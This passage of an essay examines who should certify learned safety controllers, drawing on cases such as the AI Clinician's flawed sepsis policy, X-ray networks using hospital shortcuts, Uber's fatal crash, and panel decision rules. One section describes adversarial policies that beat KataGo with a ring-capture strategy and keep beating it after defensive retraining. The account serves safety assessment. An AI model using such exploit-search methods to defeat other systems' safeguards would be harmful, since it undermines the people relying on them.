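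One patient was recovering well from heart surgery, and her doctors were gently removing excess fluid. The learned policy recommended restarting large doses of fluid and vasopressors. The model sometimes predicted that she would leave intensive care within four hours of receiving vasopressors, although doctors would first wean a patient off these drugs and watch for problems. Another patient had died of lung disease and advanced cancer, yet the model predicted survival every time. A physician who doesn't know how the model works can still see that these predictions are implausible.

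Finding the cause required knowledge of the code. The developers had cut each record off after 20 steps and attached the patient's eventual survival or death, as if the stay had ended there. The model received only the current state, not how long the patient had been in hospital, so it learned that even a critically ill patient has a moderate chance of leaving at any moment. In 52.8% of the predicted stays that ended in survival, the patient left while on vasopressors, compared with 4.9% in the training data.

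Komorowski and colleagues checked the length of the predicted stays, which averaged 14.5 steps against 14.4 in the records. But Ji and colleagues found that the distributions were quite different, with too many short stays in the predictions. An assessor who compared only the averages would have accepted the model.

The aggressive recommendation for the heart patient came from very little data. Doctors had chosen that treatment in only 6 of the 632 times the state occurred, and all six patients survived. With the most common treatment, 148 survived and 13 died. If the rare treatment were no better than the common one, all six patients would still survive about 60% of the time, since (148/161)⁶ ≈ 0.60. The 95% upper bound on the rare treatment's mortality is 39%. The learning algorithm did not account for this uncertainty and ranked the treatment with no recorded deaths higher.

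Doctors and safety engineers later examined the system together in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022). They applied AMLAS and used expert opinion and the medical literature to define four hazards, such as leaving very low blood pressure untreated. The original policy made fewer hazardous choices than doctors in three of the four situations, and the difference in the fourth was not significant. After the policy was retrained with penalties for such choices, it made 12% fewer of them overall than the doctors had. This is good evidence about the four hazards, but they did not include an unrealistic expectation of early discharge.

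Most work of this kind still relies on old records. Zhao (2026) concludes in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that a high score on historical data is not evidence that a policy will improve care.

### X-ray networks that recognised the hospital

*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) reported a neural network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays better than the average of four practising radiologists. All the images came from the US National Institutes of Health, so the comparison could not show how the network would perform on images from elsewhere.

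In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) reproduced a pneumonia-detection network and trained it on images from the NIH, from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or from both. The network trained on both sources had an area under the curve (AUC), a measure of how well it ranked images with pneumonia above images without it, of 0.931 on new images from those sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

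The combined score was also higher than the same network's scores on Mount Sinai images alone (0.805) and NIH images alone (0.733). About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1% at the NIH. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked Mount Sinai patients as more likely to be ill would have scored 0.861. A network could easily learn this rule, since one trained to identify the source was right for more than 99.9% of images from each source.

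To test whether networks relied on the difference, the researchers created training sets that had the same overall share of pneumonia cases but divided those cases differently between the two sources.

| Pneumonia at the NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
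| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly an image's source predicted pneumonia, the better the network scored on images from the same sources as its training data, while its scores on images from Indiana tended to fall. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia, but the network's scores on the other images are strong evidence that it used the source as a shortcut.

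A network could also identify with perfect accuracy whether a portable Mount Sinai X-ray came from the emergency department or a ward. The researchers learned how only after looking through the images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed. A radiographer at the hospital could probably have told them this immediately, but would have had little reason to think it affected a diagnosis.

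The same problem appeared on a larger scale during the pandemic. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, copied the approach of several highly accurate COVID-19 detectors. Their developers had taken images of infected patients from one collection and images of other patients from another, so a detector could use any difference between the collections as a shortcut. The copies lost half of their predictive performance on images from new hospitals.

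Heat maps suggested that the networks were using the letters that mark the left or right side of an X-ray. DeGrave and colleagues confirmed this by swapping the markers between images, which changed the output more than swapping random patches did. They also warned that testing at another hospital can miss a shortcut that works there too, such as the way patients are positioned.

Medical knowledge may help most during data collection. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks trained to detect particular shortcuts. They detected differences in sharpness and contrast in a COVID-19 dataset assembled by computer scientists, but no such shortcuts in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Four datasets are too few to tell whether the curators' profession or something else explains this result, and the networks could detect only the kinds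 of shortcut they were trained on.

### A weakness in superhuman Go programs

KataGo, which combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, plays the board game Go far better than any human. Strong players had studied with programs like it for years, but apparently nobody had publicly described a weakness in KataGo that a computer search then found.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo and let it consult KataGo's network to predict replies to its moves. Their first opponent won by exploiting a scoring rule in computer Go. After blocking that exploit, the researchers trained a second opponent, which lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. This opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength.

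The opponent trained to beat KataGo was a poor Go player and lost even to amateurs. KataGo's success against champions was therefore no evidence that it could handle a weak player who made unusual moves. Training the opponent took level 4 knowledge of machine learning, but an amateur Go player could see that KataGo had blundered. Human experts could also learn the opponent's strategy and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

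A Go expert might also have accepted the repair too soon. KataGo's developer added examples of the attack to its training, and the program then never lost to the original opponent. But when Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained that opponent further, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, its win rate rose to 92%. They then trained a version of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. A new opponent, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program, still beat it in 81% of games. The new rings looked only slightly different to humans, who could defend against any of them with about the same effort. An expert could easily assume that the program, like a person, could handle the others once it had learned to handle one.

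A train does not face an opponent looking for its weaknesses, so its controller could have a similar flaw for years without causing an accident. Developers can use a simulator to search for combinations of light, clothing and posture that make the controller miss a person. An assessor at level 3 can ask for this search, and for a new one after every repair.

### A pedestrian away from a crosswalk

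In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself at night in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road. The missing expertise in this case was knowledge of roads. The car used cameras, radar and laser sensors to detect and classify objects and predict their paths. Uber staff had judged it ready for public roads with a safety operator behind the wheel, and no outside assessor had to approve that decision.

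The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's recorded data. The sensors had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded its record of her earlier movement each time it changed the label. It therefore failed to predict that she would keep crossing. The NTSB found that the design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

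Every driver knows that people do this. A road-safety engineer reading the list of situations covered by the design would probably have noticed the omission, even without understanding how the classifier worked. The consequences of a changing label were harder to foresee, and investigators needed the software's internal records to discover them.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the Uber operator's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone. It also criticised Uber's procedures for assessing risk and supervising operators. A road-safety expert on the team might therefore have changed little if nobody had been responsible for acting on the expert's objections.

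### School buses in Austin

A more recent case is Waymo, which operates driverless cars in several American cities. They rely heavily on neural networks, and the company itself judges whether the cars are safe enough for the road. In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses around twenty times while children could have been getting on or off. The federal road safety regulator had already opened an investigation after a similar incident in Atlanta.

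The district found the violations with cameras on its buses. Its staff needed to know the traffic law and what the recordings showed, but nothing about deep learning. Waymo updated its software and issued a recall in December 2025, but the district had recorded further violations after the company first said it had made changes.

Waymo's engineers certainly knew that cars must stop for school buses, so unlike Uber's designers, they had not overlooked the situation. They had misjudged how reliably the cars would obey the rule, and apparently how well the first changes had worked. The fault may have been in conventional code rather than in a trained network. Wherever the fault lay, the school district's staff had the clearest view of the failure, and an assessor could have asked for the district's recordings.

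### A pneumonia model that doctors could read

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a well-known counterexample, in which clinical knowledge exposed a flaw in a learned model without deep-learning expertise. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate.

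Another model, trained on the same data, consisted of readable rules. One rule assigned a lower risk of dying to patients with asthma. Doctors recognised this as dangerous, because asthma makes pneumonia more serious. They could also explain that the risk was lower because hospitals had sent these patients straight to intensive care, where prompt treatment saved many of them. Using the rule to send asthma patients home would have deprived them of the treatment that made their risk look low.

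More test data from the same hospitals would only have confirmed the rule, because the rule correctly described what had happened there. The AI Clinician's records have the same weakness, since they also show outcomes only under the treatments doctors chose.

The researchers decided not to use the neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern, and they could not tell what other dangerous patterns it contained. Caruana and colleagues later used a type of model that graphs the effect of each factor, which lets doctors find such patterns and remove them.

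A readable explanation may not be enough by itself, since the clinicians in the experiment with biased models did no better when explanations revealed the bias. The asthma rule had the advantage that its error was written in clinical terms. A rail engineer cannot count on that, because a heat map of a braking network is less explicit.

### When experts can trust their intuition

Research on expert judgement helps explain why skill in one task failed to carry over to another. In *Competence in Experts* (1992), the psychologist James Shanteau compared fields in which experts perform well, such as livestock judging and chess, with fields in which they perform poorly, such as parole decisions and stockbroking. Experts tend to do well when the task is repetitive, what they judge stays the same, and they learn whether they were right.

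Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied the skilled intuition of firefighters, concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that intuition is reliable only if the situation offers stable cues to what will happen and the person has had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. They added that confidence is a poor sign of accuracy, and that professionals can have real expertise in some of their tasks but not others.

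| Person and question | Stable cues | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care doctor: will this drug raise the patient's blood pressure? | Yes, for the most part | Within about half an hour |
| Go player: is this a good move? | Yes | In every game |
| Machine learning specialist: will this change raise the test score? | Often | After every training run |
| Assessor: is this controller safe enough? | Few | Rare, late or absent |

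The physician who examined the AI Clinician's predictions was relying on clinical experience. Doctors see many patients come off vasopressors, so we can trust their sense that nobody leaves intensive care on a large dose. But few have seen how a policy that scored well on old records performs on new patients.

Machine learning specialists get a lot of feedback, but most of it is test scores, which can stay high even when a network relies on a shortcut. Their intuition about what makes a network score well may be excellent and still mislead them about safety.

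Assessors of learned controllers have little chance to develop reliable intuition. Some cues are stable. A random split of video clips, for example, is a warning sign in any project. But a smooth ride on an ordinary day reveals much less about a network than about a human driver, and an update can change how the network behaves.

Feedback is even scarcer. Suppose an assessor approves three controllers a year, one in ten has a serious hidden defect, and three in ten of those defects come to light within five years of the first approval. After five years, the assessor will have approved 15 controllers and can expect to have learned of fewer than one mistake (15 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.45). A rejected controller never enters service, so nobody finds out whether it was safe.

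Authorities can create some of the missing feedback. Monthly reports after approval, such as those the Dutch authority receives from Tesla, help if they reach the people who made the decision. Practice on safety cases with planted defects would show assessors within a day what they had missed, though only among the kinds of defect that somebody thought to plant. Until assessors have had such practice, an authority should ask them for reasons that others can check rather than rely on their general impression of a controller.

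### Why failures are easier to find than successes

Cases like these reach the public because something went wrong. If a signalling engineer with no knowledge of deep learning approves an obstacle detector that works for twenty years, nobody is likely to write about it. The published cases therefore show how a review can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often reviews fail.

Collections of failure cases make the most common kind of review look the worst. Suppose experts from a single discipline review 80 systems and mixed panels review 20, and both miss a serious flaw in one system out of ten. The single-discipline experts will miss flaws in eight systems and the mixed panels in two, although both groups did equally well. It is also easy to name the expert who should have been present after a failure, but beforehand there may have been dozens of plausible candidates.

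Which flaws become known also depends on whether outsiders have access to the system. They could examine the AI Clinician because its creators had published the code, and they could attack KataGo because anyone can download it. A manufacturer's braking network could have worse flaws that outsiders have no chance to find.

*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* compares two systems that warn of sepsis. Independent researchers found that the widely used Epic Sepsis Model caught only 33% of cases and that only 12% of its alarms were correct. The other system, TREWS, did well in a study of more than 590,000 patient encounters, in which mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff acted on an alarm within three hours. Patients who received a quick response may have differed in other ways, so the system may explain only part of the difference in mortality.

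Readers cannot use either result to compare types of assessor unless they know who approved each system and what those people knew. Approval authorities could record the assessors' backgrounds for every controller, including rejected ones, along with any defects found later. A few dozen complete records would give a better estimate of how often each type of assessor misses a flaw than a much longer list of famous failures.

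## Specialist, domain engineer or mixed panel

Until authorities keep such records, the choice of signatory has to rest on what each kind of expert can find and on research into how groups decide. A mixed panel of domain experts and machine learning specialists can find more defects than either group could alone. It loses much of this advantage if members keep findings to themselves or if its decision rule ignores defects that only one member noticed.

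### The case for each signatory

A machine learning specialist can check things that other assessors have to take on trust. With access to the data, a specialist can search for near-duplicates, retrain the network without them and measure how far the test score falls. This makes a specialist the assessor most likely to find leakage. But a specialist has little basis for judging whether a hazard list is complete. If the list omits crouching people, rerunning the tests will not reveal the omission.

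A domain engineer knows what the controller must never do, and whether a given failure would kill someone or delay a train. The engineer may not need to be able to build a network. Under the ISA Working Group's *Competency Framework for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2013), the British guidance for assessors in all industries, an assessor need not always be able to carry out a technique such as a hazard study, although understanding it helps. On that principle, an engineer at level 3 could request a search for near-duplicates and have someone else run it.

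The engineer may also be the first domain expert to question the task itself. In *What Makes An Expert?*, Díaz and Smith (2024) reviewed 112 publications on the development of machine learning systems that mentioned experts or non-experts in their titles. Experts mostly supplied data or explained facts about their field. There were only four instances of experts helping to decide what the system should predict and how people should use it. The sample is a rough snapshot of research, and a railway project may involve its engineers much earlier. If it doesn't, an assessor from the railway gives the project a late chance to notice that the developers have solved the wrong problem.

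A job title is a poor guide to who has relevant domain knowledge. Díaz and Smith describe a study in which social work students and members of a local community labelled Twitter posts that might predict violence. The community members recognised references to gangs that the students missed, despite the students' formal training. Similarly, a track worker may know better than a signalling engineer where people climb through the fence.

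A mixed panel combines these strengths, and some defects can't be found and explained without both. A physician recognised that the AI Clinician's predictions were implausible, and people who could read its code found out why. A panel works this well only if its members can understand one another.

### Talking competently about a field without practising it

The sociologist Harry Collins spent years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, and found that he could argue with them about technical matters although he had never done their work. He called this ability interactional expertise. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, distinguish it from contributory expertise, the ability to do the work itself. They argue that interactional expertise, which comes from long immersion in practitioners' conversation, can support technical judgements as good as a practitioner's.

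In an imitation game, judges compare answers from a practitioner and from someone who only talks like one, to test whether they can tell the two apart. The sociologist Harry Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered seven questions set by an expert. According to *Faking it for physicists* (2006), nine researchers in the field then tried to pick the real physicist. Seven were unsure and two chose Collins.

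The test made this easier than it sounds, because it barred mathematical questions and the organisers edited the answers to remove stylistic clues. Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, a review of an earlier book by Collins and Evans, objects that mathematics is central to experimental physicists' work. The reviewer would rather have a physicist from another field referee a paper on gravitational waves than a sociologist who could pass the test, because experience of doing physics carries over. The same reasoning favours a safety engineer who has assessed several other complex technologies over someone who has only learned the vocabulary of deep learning.

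Collins also gives an example of what interactional expertise can do. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, director of the LIGO project, which was building detectors 4 kilometres long. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reached the necessary noise level, so the extra length would supply the rest of the required sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which builds up more light in the instrument. It had not, but the large detectors would need to. Barish agreed that the new configuration could bring new noise, but considered this a technical problem, not a fundamental one.

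An assessor who accepts a detector's test score but asks whether the test used the compressed network that will run on the train is asking a level 3 question. Collins did the same in accepting the prototype's result but giving a specific reason why it might not carry over to the full-sized detector.

Interactional expertise is different from level 3 and doesn't guarantee that an assessor will ask the right questions. Someone who could pass for a machine learning practitioner in conversation would probably share practitioners' blind spots, and those who examined the bird classifier did not consider hidden shortcuts until a researcher prompted them. Such fluency may also be unnecessary, because an assessor needs to understand only a limited set of ways in which evidence can mislead and could fail an imitation game on most other topics.

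Collins and Evans give reasons to doubt short courses. They do not accept classroom teaching as a substitute for immersion, and Collins warns that a clear explanation can leave readers feeling that they understand a subject when they don't. One of their criteria for expertise is whether a person knows, without a formal explanation, which publications specialists take seriously. An engineer fresh from a course might accept a published benchmark that specialists know to be full of duplicates. Collins and Evans also suggest that interactional expertise decays without regular contact with practitioners, which matters in a field that changes as fast as deep learning.

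Their standard comes from frontier physics. Asking how developers divided their recordings is much simpler than arguing about noise in an interferometer, and a course may be enough to prepare an engineer to ask it. To judge an unexpected answer, the engineer would benefit from working beside specialists for some months, and a panel provides that contact as part of the job.

Someone who can question a decision is not necessarily the right person to make it. Collins left the decision about LIGO to Barish, who was accountable for it, and wrote of his own part that "nothing turns on what I think". Collins suggested that interactional expertise might deserve more weight where the public is at risk. Certification is such a case, but someone must still be accountable for the result.

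### Choosing between experts who disagree

Suppose a specialist on a panel says an overlap between training and test recordings is harmless, while a rail engineer says it invalidates the result. The official who has to approve the train knows neither field well. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably trust one expert over another, and lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third-party assessments of the experts (including credentials), the experts' interests, and their track records.

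If the official cannot judge the arguments directly, Goldman suggests watching how the specialist and the engineer respond to each other. If the engineer answers each of the specialist's points and the specialist never answers the engineer's, that is some evidence that the engineer understands the question better. Speed and polish are less reliable signs, because people can acquire them by practising debate.

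Additional experts help only if they could have caught the first one's mistake. Goldman expresses this as a condition on probabilities. Let H be the claim that the controller is safe, and suppose that expert X believes it. Agreement from expert Y adds evidence only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

Suppose an expert approves 90% of safe controllers and 30% of unsafe ones, and an official starts with even odds that the controller is safe. One approval raises the probability to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. A second approval, from an equally good expert working independently, raises it to 90%. But if the second expert only reads the first one's report, and agrees with 80% of such reports whether they are right or wrong, the probability stays at 75%. An authority that recognises another country's approval without doing its own review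 is close to this case.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2006) accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's general principle is false and that his proof of it rests on an illegitimate assumption. The official can avoid much of this dispute by asking what the second expert examined, because a new search of the data adds evidence whether Goldman or Coady is right.

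Information about experts' interests is easier to obtain. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole difference, because companies may choose to study their most promising drugs. The difference is still large enough to justify asking which experts hope to work for the controller's manufacturer.

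Goldman thinks track records may be the best source of evidence. A novice can't check an astronomer's eclipse forecast when it is made, but anyone can check it on the day. Before the train makes a new set of recordings, the official can set up a similar check by having both experts write down the miss rate they expect. If the specialist predicts 1% and the engineer 5%, even someone who understands neither argument can learn from the result.

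*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about whether a novice can reliably reach a better-justified belief by judging the experts. If the experts disagree about leakage, the official does not have to choose between them, because a test on separate recordings would settle the question. But no test can settle how many unnecessary emergency stops are acceptable for each collision avoided, and the official needs to understand that disagreement well enough to see that it concerns values as well as facts.

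### An invented example: two reviewers and a decision rule

How a panel combines its members' findings can matter more than who sits on it. Suppose half the defects in a safety case are domain defects, such as a missing hazard, and half are learning defects, such as leakage. Each reviewer independently finds 60% of the defects in their own field and 10% of those in the other. A single reviewer of either kind then catches (60% + 10%)/2, or 35%, of all defects.

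When a mixed pair acts on anything either member finds, it misses a defect only if both members miss it. The chance of that is 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%, so the pair catches 64%. If it acts only on what both members find, it catches 0.6 × 0.1, or 6%.

| Reviewers and rule | Domain defects caught | Learning defects caught | All defects caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| Specialist alone | 10% | 60% | 35% |
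| Two engineers, acting on any finding | 84% | 19% | 52% |
| Engineer and specialist, acting on any finding | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| Engineer and specialist, acting only on shared findings | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Two engineers and a specialist, acting on majority findings | 41% | 12% | 26% |

Adding a second engineer raises the total from 35% to 52%, so part of the mixed pair's advantage comes from having two people. The remaining 12 points come from pairing an engineer with a specialist. A panel of three that decides by majority does worse than one person working alone, because the engineers will usually outvote the specialist on defects the engineers cannot see.

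Suppose two reviewers each check 40 sound claims in a safety case and wrongly object to 5% of them. Together they will raise about four false objections, which is manageable if each one leads to a request for an explanation or a test. If every objection automatically blocked approval, a controller with no defects would pass only about 2% of the time (0.95⁸⁰ ≈ 0.02). A panel member should therefore be able to open an inquiry alone, but an unsupported objection should not be enough to reject the controller.

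The example also gives a rough idea of how much deep-learning literacy helps. If training raised the share of learning defects the engineer catches from 10% to 30%, an engineer working alone would catch 45% of all defects instead of 35%. The mixed pair would improve only from 64% to 68%, because the specialist already finds many of the same defects. Training would also make the engineer less likely to dismiss a sound objection from the specialist, a benefit not included in these figures.

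These percentages are invented, and it is optimistic to assume that the two reviewers miss defects independently. Some defects are hard for everyone to find, particularly when the developer has left out the document that would reveal them. Two reviewers would then miss many of the same defects and together catch fewer than 64%.

### Facts that only one member knows

The calculation assumes that reviewers report everything they find. Psychologists have tested this assumption with hidden profiles, tasks in which the best choice becomes clear only when group members combine what they each know.

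*Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives an example with two job candidates and three judges. Candidate A has six good points and three bad ones, while B has three good points and six bad ones. All the judges know A's three bad points and B's three good ones. Each judge also knows two of A's good points and two of B's bad ones that the other judges don't. Every judge therefore knows two good points and three bad ones about A, and three good points and two bad ones about B. All three would vote for B, even though A is the better candidate.

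Weighting the votes by confidence doesn't solve this. In an example from *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*, three people all know the same two pieces of incriminating evidence about a suspect, and each also knows one exonerating piece that the others don't. Each would vote guilty with some confidence, although together they know of three exonerating pieces and only two incriminating. A panel should therefore collect its members' findings before it asks for their verdicts.

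Real groups often fail to do this. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. *Consilience* (2026) summarises the main finding: groups discussed much more of the information that everyone had than of the information only one member had. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, which also cites the meta-analysis, reports that groups with information divided among their members were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information.

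A safety case can easily create a hidden profile. Every panel member reads the summary, with its clean test record and list of satisfied requirements. Only the specialist opens the file on how the team divided the recordings, and only the engineer notices that all the test drives took place in summer. In the invented example, both reviewers notice 6% of the defects, and only one or the other notices a further 58%. If they mention all of the shared findings but only half of the others, the pair catches 6% + 29%, or 35%, no more than a single reviewer would.

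Inspection may suffer less from this than the experiments suggest. Choosing a candidate means weighing many small points, whereas someone who has found test clips in the training set can show them to the others. How a group understands its task also matters. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (1992), university students read a murder mystery and discussed it in groups. When members held different clues, 67% of the groups that believed they had enough evidence to solve the case found the culprit, compared with 35% of those that believed the evidence was insufficient and they had to make a judgement. A panel might do better if its chair asks which claims fail and how anyone could show it before asking whether the system is acceptable overall.

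Sharing findings more thoroughly should also help. The simplest way is for each panel member to submit written findings before the first meeting, and for the panel then to go through every one. Members can still misjudge a finding after they hear it, because people tend to interpret new facts in favour of the view they already hold, so they should not announce a verdict at the start.

A panel could also appoint a devil's advocate to argue against approval. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but had more personal conflict. Similar experiments suggest the benefit may shrink when the crucial information is more deeply hidden. That is plausible, since an advocate who does not know how the developers divided their recordings cannot argue about it.

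Discussion can even lead to worse decisions when one member is much better at the task. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* describes experiments in which pairs made joint decisions about what they had seen. Pairs with similar ability did better than their better member alone, while pairs with very different ability did worse. An engineer and a specialist are usually unequal at judging any particular defect. If they settle a question about leakage by giving their opinions equal weight, their answer may be less accurate than the specialist's own.

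### Giving each reader a different task

Panel members can preserve what they notice by writing down their findings, and giving each member a different reading task may widen the range of what they notice. In the 1990s Victor Basili and colleagues developed perspective-based reading for software requirements. One reader, as the designer, sketches a design from the document. Another, as the tester, writes test cases, and a third, as the user, describes how to operate the system. A gap in the requirements becomes obvious when it stops a reader from finishing the task.

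The researchers tested perspective-based reading with professional developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, comparing it with the developers' usual way of reading on both general documents and documents from NASA's own work. Perspective-based reading was better wherever the difference was statistically significant, but it helped more with the general documents. The developers may have fallen back on habit when they read familiar material, and a signalling engineer reading a signalling safety case could do the same. The researchers calculated team results by combining individual results, so the results weren't affected by members keeping quiet in meetings.

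A later Swedish experiment with 30 students found no significant difference between the defects that the three perspectives revealed. But students have much the same background, whereas a physician and a data scientist already differ, and assigned tasks could add to that difference. Nobody seems to have tested this on the safety case of a learned controller.

For the driverless train, the engineer could write a timetable of one winter day on the line, including the weather, light and people near the track, and mark which moments the tests cover. The specialist could trace 50 random test clips to their original recordings and check whether those recordings also appear in the training data. They could then compare results, because a near-duplicate is most serious when it inflates the score for a dangerous situation.

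Research on development teams suggests that a panel should look first at the points where data scientists and other engineers depend on each other's work. In a 2022 study, Nadia Nahar and colleagues interviewed 45 practitioners at 28 organisations about building products with machine learning. The difficulties between the two groups centred on requirements, training data and integrating the model into the product, and often came down to poor communication and documentation. Assessors from different disciplines also hand over to each other at these points. If the vehicle engineers wrote "detect people" and the data scientists took this to mean standing adults, each team's documents can look complete, and someone has to read both to find the defect.

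Organisations can combine disciplines earlier, when they decide what auditors should ask. TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company, developed an audit catalogue for machine learning with the Institute for Machine Learning at Johannes Kepler University Linz and presented it in 2021. The catalogue covers software development, functional requirements, data quality, data protection and ethics. Its first version applied only to supervised learning in low-risk applications, so it would not have covered a network that brakes a train. The collaboration is still a useful model for writing checklists that many auditors can share.

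### Vetoes, dissent and the signature

The rules mostly let a team supply the required competence jointly, but give little guidance on how the team should reach decisions. The ISA Working Group goes slightly further: it wants the team as a whole to be competent for the system, with a written justification, and expects each assessor to know their own limits. It also describes a lead assessor, who is responsible for the whole assessment and usually has several years of experience in the domain or a qualification such as chartered engineer. In practice, this would often put a domain engineer in charge of a panel that includes a machine learning specialist.

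A domain engineer leading the panel could overrule the specialist without understanding the objection. To prevent this, the panel could let any member suspend approval until the developer has answered a specific, written objection. The member who raised the objection would normally decide whether the answer is good enough. If the lead disagreed, they could close the objection, but would have to give reasons and attach the member's dissent to the report. The approving authority would then see the disagreement and could order another test.

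The power to suspend is weaker than a full veto, which would let a member block a sound controller indefinitely, out of excessive caution or to benefit a competitor. With only a right to comment, the specialist's objection might end up unread in an appendix. Suspension leaves the missing evidence to the developer, who is best able to produce it, and the written dissent makes it harder for the lead to ignore a good argument.

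A panel that signs jointly risks social loafing, the tendency of people to make less effort when they share responsibility and nobody can single out the person who failed, as in a tug of war. If five people sign the sentence "the panel considers the controller safe", each may have relied on the other four.

Members can instead sign for specific claims. The specialist might sign that the test data were independent of the training data, and the engineer that the list of encounters covers the hazards on the line. The lead would sign for the conclusion, including how the members' claims fit together. In the invented case of 3,000 clean encounters, the specialist could truthfully certify that 300 recordings were independent, and the engineer that some of them showed crouching people. The lead can't delegate the job of noticing if only four of the 300 did, and so needs enough deep-learning literacy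 to understand the specialist's statement and see what it doesn't cover.

### Cost, scarcity and independence

A panel costs more than a single assessor, but the increase may be small relative to the cost of the whole review. A specialist working for 20 days at €1,500 a day would cost €30,000. That would have added about 8% to the disputed €365,000 bill Tesla received from the Dutch authority for five months of work. The same sum could be prohibitive for a small company with a simple product. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, expect smaller manufacturers of machinery to struggle with the cost and labour of AI safety work even before they pay an assessor.

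An authority could reduce the cost by matching the panel to the system's risk and novelty. The ISA Working Group recommends checking competence more rigorously where failure would be more serious or the design is untried. A network that copies a well-understood controller within narrow limits might need a specialist for two days, while a network that replaces a driver's eyesight might need one for the whole assessment.

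A shortage of qualified assessors is harder to overcome. Locherer and colleagues cite a possible shortage of notified bodies for safety systems that use AI, and say that the workload must be manageable given assessors' knowledge and staffing. If the law required a machine learning specialist on every panel, approvals might stall, or panels might appoint poorly qualified people. One specialist could serve several panels by concentrating on the data, the choice of model and the tests. Domain engineers at level 3 would make this easier by resolving routine questions and calling the specialist for difficult ones.

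Someone also has to judge whether the specialist is competent. The ISA Working Group advises that an organisation hiring an assessor should have the expertise to check the assessor's claims, or get help from a safety adviser. An authority with no machine learning knowledge would have to choose specialists by their credentials and confidence. An authority therefore needs at least one permanent employee who can set a realistic test for candidates and mark the answers.

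Specialists may also lack independence, since many of those who know a type of controller best have worked for its developers or hope to. An authority can require them to declare such links and exclude them from cases involving recent employers. University researchers are an alternative, although their departments may depend on industry funding. A mixed panel offers some protection if the domain engineer comes from a different field, because a manufacturer would have to influence two people with different careers. But both face the same pressure if they work for a technical service that depends on the manufacturer's fees.

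The way an authority tests the controller can affect how independent its assessors remain. Locherer and colleagues warn that a network could memorize a fixed catalogue of tests, such as detecting a standard black cylinder. They suggest that the authority could create representative test data that the developer has never seen, or closely supervise development. Close supervision would reduce the assessors' independence, as early involvement did in safe.trAIn. Secret test data avoid this problem, and a mixed panel is well suited to creating them because the domain engineer can choose the situations and the specialist can check that the training set contains nothing too similar.

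### Language models as reviewers

A language model could make a panel cheaper by reading the whole safety case and listing possible defects. It could also write code to look for near-duplicates, which would give a domain engineer some of the abilities of level 4. Safety organisations are already considering such uses. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the UK's nuclear regulator, mentions generating safety cases as a possible application. Its overview of recent publications includes a NASA report on proposals to produce or assess safety arguments with language models.

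No 2026 study appears to have measured how many planted defects language models find in the safety case of a learned controller, or how many false objections they raise. The closest evidence concerns groups of models. *Consilience* reports that Li, Naito and Shirado gave hidden-profile tasks to 15 models from four families in 2025. The groups often agreed on a wrong answer even though their members together had enough information to find the right one. Larger models, and models with stronger general reasoning, were not reliably better at pooling what they knew.

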